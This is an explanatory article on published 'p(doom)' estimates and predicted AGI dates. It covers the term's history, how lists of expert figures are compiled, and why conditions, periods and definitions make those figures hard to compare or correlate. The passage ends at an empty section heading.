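# Compiled public statements of AI doom probabilities and predicted AGI dates

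## The two numbers and why people pair them

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. An AGI date is the year by which a person expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Researchers, executives and commentators give both figures in interviews, essays and posts. Volunteers, campaigners, encyclopedia editors and academics copy them into lists. Each figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, based on that person's own definitions, so two people who both say "20%" may have different events in mind.

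People have long discussed the two numbers together. At parties of AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, guests open conversations with "What are your timelines?" (how soon will AI reach some level of ability?) or "What's your p(doom)?" Newcomers to the subject also combine them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026), who used to worry more about climate change than about AI, imagines coming to believe that there is a 30% chance AI kills everyone within five years. He asks how a grandfather with that belief could face his grandson without working to reduce the risk, and adds that some circles would not find the figure extreme. Both the probability and the time frame matter here, because the same 30% spread over three centuries would weigh differently on most people.

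### Where "p(doom)" came from

The earliest known use of the term p(doom) is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in probability, reasoning and AI. Replying to a gloomy post about the state of civilisation, Tyler wondered why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested attention-seeking as one reason, writing that "Doom sells." The comment was about predictions of the end of the world in general, and its examples included the Doomsday Clock. People began using the term specifically for AI only later.

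For more than a decade, "p(doom)" was shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. In May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By December, the New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" that was sweeping Silicon Valley.

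In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects to calling P(doom) a "statistic". Shendruk argues that nobody has counted or calculated anything and that the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign". This is right about where the figures come from, and many of the people who give them say much the same. The term P(doom) nonetheless reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A month later, the economist Tim Harford found the term "suddenly mainstream". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that a "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

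### What a p(doom) figure covers

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The choice of definition can more than double one person's number. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't specify an outcome.

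The period a forecast covers matters as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade", so by about 2036. Shendruk, retelling the claim a week later, gave the deadline as 2030. Many experts name no period, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and "20%" can then mean within twenty years, this century or all of time. Some forecasts specify both the outcome and the period. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of a given size by a given year. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

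Then there is the question of what the speaker takes for granted. A conditional estimate assumes that somebody builds AGI, or builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and gives the probability of doom in that case. An unconditional estimate also counts the chance that AGI never comes, or comes after the period in question. If disasters from weaker AI are left aside, the two are linked by a multiplication:

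unconditional p(doom) = (chance of AGI within the period) × (chance of doom if AGI comes within the period)

Suppose somebody gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and catastrophe by that year a 25% chance if it does. The conditional estimate is 25% and the unconditional one is 10%, and an interviewer may report either. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a conditional figure of 50% if somebody creates superintelligence. Bengio's "around, like, 20 per cent" from July 2023 is closer to an unconditional one. Its inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two alone multiply to more than 25%, so something else in Bengio's reasoning must have lowered the total. A risk estimate of this kind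 already depends on when the speaker expects AGI to arrive.

### What an AGI date is

The definition of AGI also varies. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review, calls it "a slippery concept", usually taken to mean technology "that can do whatever humans can do, and better", which is a higher standard than matching people. Some forecasters avoid the term and define their own milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers and have no AI.

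Most forecasters spread their probability over many years, so a list needs one number to summarize each forecast. The best choice is usually the median date, the year by which the person gives AGI a 50% chance. Before his latest update, for instance, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of Lifland's, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The median is also the figure people are most likely to have given in the past. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland calls it the summary statistic with the most past data on his and Kokotajlo's views, including many public statements.

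The median is easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades, so forecasts typically have a long right tail, which puts the mode before the median. Readers who took a median date from the title of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), got one that was too early. Seven months after publication, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

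AGI dates have an advantage over p(doom) because they can be publicly proven wrong. Harford recalls psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions, which is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. This works for AGI if the threshold is clear, but Harford calls it "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans.

### One person, both figures: Shane Legg in 2011

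A pair is one person's p(doom) and predicted AGI date, recorded as a single data point. In a same-source pair, both come from the same interview or text, so the reader can be sure that the person held both views at the same time.

One of the oldest pairs comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed experts including Legg questions about the risks of AI and posted their replies on the site. An editor called the series "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out" in one version of LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai*, but Kruel's questions were more precise than those most podcast hosts have asked since.

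Kruel asked Legg by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg's entire answer was "2018, 2028, 2050", so his median date can be read directly as 2028.

Kruel then asked how probable human extinction would be as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that it "depends a lot on how you define things". He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added, "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." Fifteen years later, Hinton told the BBC nearly the same thing, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

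Legg's pair is 2028 and 5–50%, which leaves out much of what he said. The date assumes no wars or disasters. The risk estimate has a stronger condition than usual, since Kruel asked about AI that somebody had built badly, and Legg never said how likely that was. If he had thought it an even chance, his probability of extinction following human-level AI of any kind would have been about half as high, assuming well-built AI carries no such risk. The range is also so wide that Legg could be counted among either the calm or the alarmed, and at least one current list dates the estimate to 2025.

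Even the date is less definite than it looks, because Legg gave 2028 as a median in one text and as a mean in another. On the last day of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve with a long right-hand tail) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The median of such a curve lies between its mode and its mean, here at about 2027, so the two versions differ by only about a year.

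### From pairs to a correlation

One person's AGI date and p(doom) can't show whether the two beliefs are related. That takes answers from many people and a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The date-risk correlation is the correlation between AGI date and p(doom) across people. A negative value means that people who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher p(doom). The sign can confuse readers because saying that short timelines "go with" high risk sounds like a positive correlation, but a sooner AGI date is a smaller number.

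Take four invented people with fixed AGI dates, and three versions of what they might say about doom:

| Person | AGI date | p(doom), version 1 | p(doom), version 2 | p(doom), version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2028 | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Ben | 2032 | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Chloe | 2040 | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Dev | 2060 | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| **Rank correlation** | | **−1** | **0** | **+1** |

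In version 1, each later date comes with a lower p(doom). In version 2, the date doesn't help predict p(doom). In version 3, each later date comes with a higher p(doom), as might happen if Dev thought that only a very advanced and distant kind of AI could be dangerous.

The bottom row uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. Each person gets a rank on each figure, counting from the lowest value. If *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks, and *n* is the number of people, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). In version 2, Ana ranks 1st on date and 2nd on p(doom), Ben 2nd and 4th, Chloe 3rd and 1st, and Dev 4th and 3rd. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so *S* is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

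Rank correlation suits this material because a few people give extreme answers. If Dev changed his date from 2060 to 2200, the rank correlation would stay the same, but the more common Pearson correlation would change because it uses the actual distances between values. No correlation measure is reliable with a tiny sample. If the p(doom) figures were assigned to four people at random, the perfect order of version 1 would come up once in 24 tries on average.

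### Why the answer matters

Readers of the lists mainly want to know whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more. They care because the answer bears on a dispute over whether the two beliefs form a single outlook that people must accept or reject as a whole.

In the second half of 2025, after OpenAI's model GPT-5 had disappointed many users, two White House advisers treated the date of AGI and the risk from AI as one question. David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". If fear of AI depends on AGI being close, a later date should reduce it. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Most of the AI safety advocates in the same round of 20 interviews had moved their dates slightly later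 over the past year, and they were as committed as before. This is some evidence for Russell's view, though the advocates have a cause to defend. However, it concerns how individuals change their minds, while a correlation between dates and risk estimates compares different people at one time. Worried people might expect AGI sooner than unworried people do, and still stay worried when their own dates slip.

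Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts gave a less flattering explanation of the single outlook in *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022). He suggested that people may first decide how gloomy they feel and then answer every specific question based on that feeling. His list of nine such questions includes AGI timelines, the difficulty of teaching values to an AI, and the difficulty of governing AI research. He thought that some pairs of answers should be correlated, but that it would be surprising if all of them were.

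Kokotajlo disagreed about timelines in particular. In the LessWrong thread *against a general factor of doom*, he replied that timelines and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", since an early AGI leaves the world less time to prepare. A negative correlation between date and risk would fit both men's views, because Heninger could attribute it to mood and Kokotajlo to sound reasoning. The correlation alone could not show which of them was right. A correlation near zero would be harder for them to explain, especially for Kokotajlo, who was already surprised that people's views were not more correlated.

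Heninger looked briefly at answers from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. He saw no correlation between the probability they gave to extinction through loss of control and the probability they gave to human-level AI within ten years, or between the other pairs of answers he checked. But he only spot-checked the data, and he doubted that these researchers were a good proxy for AI safety specialists, whose views had prompted his question.

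In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and compared the answers with their other beliefs about safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that the experts fell into two camps. One camp sees AI as a tool that people can control and gives a low p(doom), while the other sees it as an agent that people cannot control and gives a high one. People in either camp could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2070.

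## How the lists are made

Compilers collect what people happened to say on podcasts, in essays and on social media, then fit it into columns. The people quoted were not all answering the same question, as they would be in a survey, so the compiler has to choose how to enter each statement. Those choices can affect any correlation calculated from the list.

### From a statement to a row

A compiler has to decide whom to quote. Teradimich, a LessWrong user who made a table of quotations about AI from more than 800 experts in 2019, found this difficult and relied partly on taste. The table includes entrepreneurs, philosophers, futurists and the science fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Vernor Vinge, because Teradimich thought their opinions important. Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has a table of 39 people, including two Nobel laureates, two technology journalists and a live streamer called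 Destiny, but states no rule for inclusion. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) included every numerical estimate he could find, whoever had made it, in a public spreadsheet that covers human extinction and similar disasters from any cause.

Compilers rely on interviewers to ask people for their predictions. Four of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table are there because of one podcast, Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates*. Readers also send in quotations that compilers have missed. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, has collected predictions about AI every year since 2023. One of her readers suggested automating the search with a program that would gather and score the casual forecasts of the 100 or so most influential AI commentators.

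How much of a statement a list preserves depends on its columns. Aird converted every estimate to a percentage and kept the original wording in brackets, so the philosopher Toby Ord's figure for total existential risk over the next century appears as "~17% (~1 in 6)". When a reader sent him a gloomy remark by the physicist Frank Tipler that contained no number, Aird added the quotation but left the estimate cell blank rather than enter a figure such as ">50%". He explained that people who say something will happen may only mean that others should pay it more attention.

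Good lists let readers check the source. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, links each percentage in its *List of p(doom) values* to its source. Aird also added a column recording whether he had properly read each source, and for several rows he had not. Some sources later disappear. In May 2023 the software company Humanloop published a summary of a conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and later replaced it with a notice that it had removed the text at OpenAI's request. The journalist Garrison Lovely could still quote the summary in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* because web archives had kept a copy.

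Someone also has to keep the lists up to date. In her 2025 collection, Taylor listed a prediction by the research group Forethought under 2035. A reader asked where the date came from, because Forethought had predicted a century of progress within ten years of transformative AI arriving, whenever that happened. Taylor had misread the prediction and replaced it with a different one from Forethought, but few errors are caught so quickly. Aird last updated his database in May 2023. He invites anyone who wants to improve it to make a new version, which he would link to in place of his own. PauseAI's page still describes Lina Khan as head of the US Federal Trade Commission and Yann LeCun as working at Meta, although both have left. The outdated job titles suggest that nobody has recently checked the numbers next to them either.

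### Lists of risk estimates

Aird started his database in April 2020, while working with the research group Convergence Analysis, because he thought people were relying on too few numbers. An informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk had given median estimates of 19% for human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction through superintelligent AI. People were still citing it twelve years later, and it had influenced Aird's choice of career before he learned that it may have had only 13 participants. He expected Ord's new book, *The Precipice*, to supply the standard figures for the next dozen years.

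Aird saw two problems with having so few public estimates. People were making large decisions about careers and money with little information, and they were anchoring on the few figures they had seen, so their own estimates stayed close to those. He wanted to "throw anchors in many directions" and hoped they would partly cancel out. A reader who sees 0.05% and 50% in the same column also learns how much the estimators disagree. Aird thought even shaky numbers were probably more useful than words like "plausible". He considered whether the world would be better off with no public estimates, but some were already public. Without his database, people would realistically have kept quoting a handful of scattered figures as if they were definitive.

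Aird took many of his entries from the appendix to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The paper was mainly about how people had arrived at the numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results were. They found no method best overall, but complained that researchers often cited figures from badly executed studies when better ones existed.

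Estimates can differ widely even when people use the same method. In one example from Beard and colleagues, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. People who give a p(doom) on a podcast usually have no shared model. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of what the others said and then revise. A list of public statements can't provide that, because the speakers answered different questions in different years.

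Aird's database did at least record the differences. A copy from May 2020 has columns for the estimator, the year, what the person was estimating, the estimate, the source, notes, whether Aird had read the source, and whether Beard and colleagues had included it. The AI section of the main sheet has only nine rows, with estimates from James Fodor's 0.05% to Buck Shlegeris's 50%. Conditional estimates and estimates of lesser disasters each have their own sheet. In the notes beside Paul Christiano's 10%, Aird quotes him as saying, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

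Wikipedia's table is larger and more current, but much less informative about each figure. Its columns are name, photograph, P(doom), date, notes and reference, with none for when the person expects AGI. The notes describe the person ("American technology journalist") rather than the estimate, so any conditions go in footnotes below the table. Readers who don't open the footnotes can't tell that Geoffrey Irving's 50% is conditional, though it appears in the same column as an unconditional figure of under 1% for extinction by 2100. As of December 2026, nine of the 39 entries had no date, including those for Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

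PauseAI's live page lists 31 entries. Twenty-two are named people, and 18 of those also appear in Wikipedia's table, so the two lists are far from independent samples. Four are averages or other summary figures from groups, such as 44 AI safety researchers surveyed in 2021. The remaining five are physical dangers, ranked among the people by probability: a shark attack, a year of weekly BASE jumping, a gunshot wound to the chest, and Russian roulette with one pull of the trigger or with ten. One pull of a six-shooter has about a 17% chance of killing the player. Ten pulls, with the cylinder spun before each, have a 1 − (5/6)¹⁰ chance, or about 84%, and this entry sits between Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety.

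The comparison makes the percentages vivid, but it puts personal judgements on the same scale as calculable odds and counted shark attacks. PauseAI is open about its purpose. The page ends with a call to join, and the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is on the list himself, with a note that the 60% chance he gives to avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". An older build of the page started with the lowest figure, LeCun's, but the live version starts with the highest, Roman Yampolskiy's. The numbers can be accurate in either order, but visitors who read only the first few lines will get opposite impressions from the two versions.

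The two main lists have also influenced each other's contents. One of Wikipedia's sources for Yampolskiy is a March 2024 post in which he gave his probability of doom as 99.999999% and linked to PauseAI's list. A compiler looking for independent statements would have to count that post as a reaction to a list.

William Leiss and Richard Smith's chart sorts people into four groups by whether they think outside control of AI will be enough. The chart, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies their book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*. The groups run from "tractable" through "serious" and "severe" to "near-certain", the last for people who consider it impossible to align AI with human aims. If somebody gave a range, the chart shows the range. Grouping people this way shows differences in reasoning that a column of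 percentages would hide, since two people can both say 20% for unrelated reasons. It also requires more judgement from the compilers, who have to decide what each person's reasoning is before placing them.

A dot on the chart marks people with a conflict of interest, which Leiss and Smith define as leading or having co-founded a company that builds frontier AI. They call this an observation about professional constraints and say they are not accusing anyone of dishonesty. The definition leaves out other interests, so a campaigner who raises money by warning about AI, or an author selling a book on extinction, would get no dot.

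Lovely's compilation grew out of an article on whether big technology companies had invented the fear of AI doom. It quotes their leaders at length, company by company, from Microsoft to OpenAI. Lovely thought the press had paid too little attention to what the heads of the largest companies said. The compilation has almost no numbers, and its only p(doom) is Dario Amodei's 10–25%, from October 2023. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his current figure a year later, he said he had "never liked those words".

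The long quotations include views that the numerical lists miss. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." His statement touches on both timing and danger but gives neither an AGI date nor a p(doom), so he can't appear in a table that pairs the two. Lovely also notes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin seems to have made no public statement on the subject, which a numerical list can't record.

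### Lists of dates

Risk estimates and dates were kept separate partly on purpose. A reader of Aird's post offered him a combined forecast by LessWrong users, with a median date of January 2047 for human-level AGI. Aird agreed that it was relevant but left it out of his database because it wasn't an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. He asked whether anybody had collected predicted dates, and the reader pointed him to AI Impacts, which appeared to have the largest collection. Aird thought a similar spreadsheet for dates would still be valuable.

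Taylor's collections are a more recent source of dates. She calls each one a "convenience sample", meaning that she uses predictions that are easy to find and doesn't try to represent any particular group. The 2025 edition has about 75 predictions for 2026 and later, each a short quotation under the year it concerns. More than 50 are for 2030 or earlier. Taylor prefers specific claims about the near future because she can check them sooner, and every year she evaluates the earlier predictions whose dates have passed. Most of the predictions for 2025 that she evaluated overestimated progress. As jessicata points out, this may be because people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI in the short term.

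Many of the entries are forecasts about things other than AGI, such as data centres, robots at a Chinese gala and the first feature film made with AI. Even when an entry is about AGI or something like it, the year in the heading can be misleading. Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and Taylor put this under 2028. Steven Byrnes said "probably 5 to 25 years" until the next paradigm in AI, and she put that under 2050, the far end of his range. This makes sense for checking predictions, since nobody can call Byrnes wrong before then. But a reader who copied the headings as AGI dates would be mixing medians, 75% dates and the far ends of ranges.

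Some AGI date predictions come close to giving a p(doom). David Krueger, a machine learning professor, said "I think we've got about 5 years" until "the real AI", and that he expected it to lead to human extinction, probably within a few years of its development. He gave no probability for this in the quotation, but Wikipedia lists him at 75%, based on an undated podcast.

### The closest thing to a paired list

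Teradimich started sorting quotations from a single show to find out when its guests expected AGI and how likely they thought human extinction was, then decided to do the same for other experts. The resulting table has six columns: the speaker's name, the year of the statement, the expected time of AGI, the speed of takeoff (how fast progress would become once AGI existed), the future of humanity, and the source. It is the only one of these lists with separate columns for timing and danger.

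Many of the cells are empty. Teradimich found that people rarely discussed timing, takeoff and consequences in the same text, and that the great majority gave neither an exact date nor a probability. Typical entries on timing are as vague as "Machines are very far from being intelligent". One person's views can also be spread over several rows, because the table is in chronological order. The essayist Gwern Branwen appears in 2010 on the future of humanity, in 2014 on the growth of AI and in 2018 on when it would arrive. Combining the 2010 and 2018 entries into one pair would mean assuming that his views on the future of humanity stayed the same for eight years.

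Teradimich drew only a few impressions from this reading and was cautious about all of them, adding that one could find a respected expert to support almost any view. The first was that most of the experts did not expect AGI soon or foresee an intelligence explosion, and seemed optimistic. Leading figures of the twentieth century, such as Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon, also seemed gloomier on average than later ones, and older researchers gloomier than young ones. The first impression might suggest a link between expecting AGI late and worrying little about it, but it describes the majority as a whole and doesn't compare the experts within it. It also rests on decades of quotations collected before ChatGPT existed.

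No published list or plot of named people's public statements seems to give numbers for both the probability of doom and the date of AGI. Surveys can ask the same person both questions, but they usually keep the answers anonymous. Anyone who wants both numbers for public figures therefore has to combine lists, which yields fewer pairs than the length of the lists suggests. Of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table, 12 also appear in Taylor's 2025 collection, and not all of those 12 gave an AGI date there. Emad Mostaque predicted only that AI would outdo people at any job done on a screen. Yudkowsky's entry is a half-joking reply to somebody who had given humanity five years. Krueger's two statements would make a pair of roughly 2030 and 75%, but they come from separate occasions, and one of the statements is undated.

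### From lists into research

Once a list exists, people treat it as data. In the copy of Aird's database from May 2020, somebody, probably not Aird, had added columns that convert estimates of total existential risk to a common period. If a person gives a probability *p* of catastrophe within *n* years, and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

The formula converts the philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries to 0.07% a year, or about 7% per century. The column's average is 18.2% per century. The formula returns only errors for Nick Bostrom, who put the risk at 25% or more without naming a period. It also assumes a constant yearly risk for everyone, including people who expect most of the danger in the few years around the arrival of AGI.

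*xrisk questions*, a data file on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, takes the conversion further. It has rows with the same wording as Aird's, in a format software can read. The file lists Ord's "1 in 6" as a probability of 0.17 for "Yes" and 0.83 for "No", though Ord had warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude.

Aird later wrote that his original post should have discussed "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its qualifications as people repeat it, and that his database drew more attention to the numbers than to their wording and context. He also conceded that many estimates were quick guesses, and that the people who made them tended to be unusually worried about extinction already. Many had probably also seen one another's figures. This weakens his hope that the anchors would cancel out, because people who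 copy each other's errors are wrong in the same direction.

The academic paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) includes a table of predicted AGI dates for seven experts or groups. It cites "Various statements (2025)" for Geoffrey Hinton's 2028–2030 and "X posts (2025)" for Musk's 2029. Only the entries for Altman and for Kokotajlo and his colleagues match items in the bibliography, so readers can't check the other five. The Kokotajlo entry, 2027, is the modal year from the title of *AI 2027*, not a median. The paper labels Amodei's 2026–2027 a "conservative timeline", although nobody else in the table gives an earlier date.

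*The Economics of p(doom)* names its source clearly. Its two economists took nine p(doom) estimates from PauseAI's list and showed how each might arise from four separate probabilities:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI (AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people) arrives within the period, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human interests from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and can't correct itself. Setting all four to 50% gives about 19%, close to Yoshua Bengio's 20%. For Hinton, they aimed for PauseAI's figure of 50%. Wikipedia's table gives 10–20% as his considered view and over 50% as his own impression before he allows for other people's opinions, so taking his estimate from a different source would have changed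 his place in their list.

Growiec and Prettner made up the four probabilities to illustrate a formula, and in a note under their table they warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. None of the nine people supplied a *p*₁. Across the nine rows, *p*₁ has a rank correlation of about +0.4 with p(doom). Reading a high *p*₁ as a belief that AGI will come soon would therefore give a negative correlation between AGI date and risk, but that result would come entirely from the invented numbers.

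## Turning quotations into numbers

People who give a p(doom) have usually also said something about what might happen, by when, and on what assumptions. Lists keep the percentage and either move the rest to a footnote or drop it. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists four things the figure might be: the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. King then adds "Like 10 other things." The encyclopedia table of 39 people puts several of these meanings in one column.

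### Which outcome

The table gives Paul Christiano 50%. In April 2023, after quoting a few numbers on a podcast and seeing people misinterpret them, Christiano published a longer set of best guesses to clear up the confusion. The highest of them was a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. It is the sum of three parts:

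- 22% for an AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share our values end up governing the world;
- 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, during the rapid change that powerful AI brings;
- 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The table rounds Christiano's 46% to 50%. Of those 46 points, 24 involve no takeover. He separately put the chance that most people die within the ten years at 20%, with 11 points from takeovers and 9 from other causes. When a reader asked what "most" meant, he said more than half of humanity. The table's footnote reports this as about a 20% chance of "human extinction", although Christiano admitted that he had also been imprecise about the difference.

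Geoffrey Irving is also at 50% in the table, but his figure is the probability that "we all die". Christiano's closest figure is the 20%, so Irving's estimate is at least two and a half times Christiano's on roughly the same question, although the table makes them look equally worried. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* describes a more extreme case, in which two people give the same number, but one is thinking of an AI that takes humans apart for their atoms and the other of a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well.

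People who expect similar outcomes can also give very different numbers. One of King's readers invented a conversation in which Alice says 90% and Bob says 5%. Both think that humans will very probably lose power to AI, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Their numbers differ because Alice counts the loss of power as doom and Bob doesn't.

Sometimes the interviewer chooses the outcome that the probability refers to. The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page of quotations, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, that includes one from Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Her interviewer asked for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", and she said "like 20 percent or something". A compiler could easily record that as a p(doom) of 20%, but AI could kill one person,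 or a great many, without ending humanity.

### Conditions and periods

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a Time magazine article, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of "the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%, without stating a condition. The table's footnote adds the condition that somebody creates superintelligence, which Irving stated in a post 12 days later. The conditional and unconditional probabilities are probably close in Irving's case, because he expects superintelligence within roughly two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20.

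Irving also says he is "not claiming precision". He chose a figure near 50% because several basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them in time. His 50% therefore reflects ignorance more than calculation, and a compiler who ranks it above someone else's 46% is reading too much into a four-point difference.

Evan Hubinger's entry gives a probability above 10% that all humans will die within ten years, so both the outcome and the period are clear. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) kept the ten years. Less than two weeks later, the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened the period to about four years. If the risk were exactly 10% over the decade and the same every year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

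Converting the figure to a longer period is no safer than converting it to a shorter one. Converting 10% per decade to a century, as somebody did with other estimates in the copy of Aird's database, would give 65%, which Hubinger never said. A compiler can safely infer only that his figure for a longer period is also above 10%.

Some speakers leave the period open on purpose. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, is also listed at 50% in the table, but he gave that figure for "an undefined time period", according to If Anyone Builds It. The choice of period can matter a lot. One of Christiano's readers gave a 60% chance of doom overall and a 10% chance of extinction by 2050, while Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave 12% and at least 9%. The reader's overall figure is five times Buterin's, but their figures for 2050 are about the same.

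The gap between someone's short-term and long-term p(doom) can also reflect their view of current AI. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* suggests that people who expect today's language models to fall short of AGI, but expect real AGI to be hard to control, might give a low p(doom) before 2030 and a high one before 2100, so they would look like optimists or pessimists depending on the period used.

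### Whose opinion

Geoffrey Hinton's row has two figures, above 50% and 10–20%, both from a question-and-answer session in June 2024. Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50%, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10–20%. Forecasters call the higher figure an independent impression and the lower one an all-things-considered view.

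Hinton has good reason to act on his considered view of 10–20%, since the people who disagree with him may know something he doesn't. But his independent impression is more useful for a list. Some of the people whose opinions lowered his estimate may have their own rows, so averaging his considered view with theirs could count their opinions twice. When people defer to one another, their figures also become more alike than their reasoning. However, few other speakers say which kind of figure they are giving, so a compiler who uses Hinton's independent impression may be comparing it with other people's considered views.

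Most retellings give only one of Hinton's two figures. *If Anyone Builds It* includes only the remark about more than 50%, while Axios gives only the 10–20%. The 10–20% is also ambiguous on its own, because sources attach it to different outcomes. TechSpot reported it in 2025 as the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans, and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Hinton gives many interviews, so he may have said both.

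### Ranges and missing numbers

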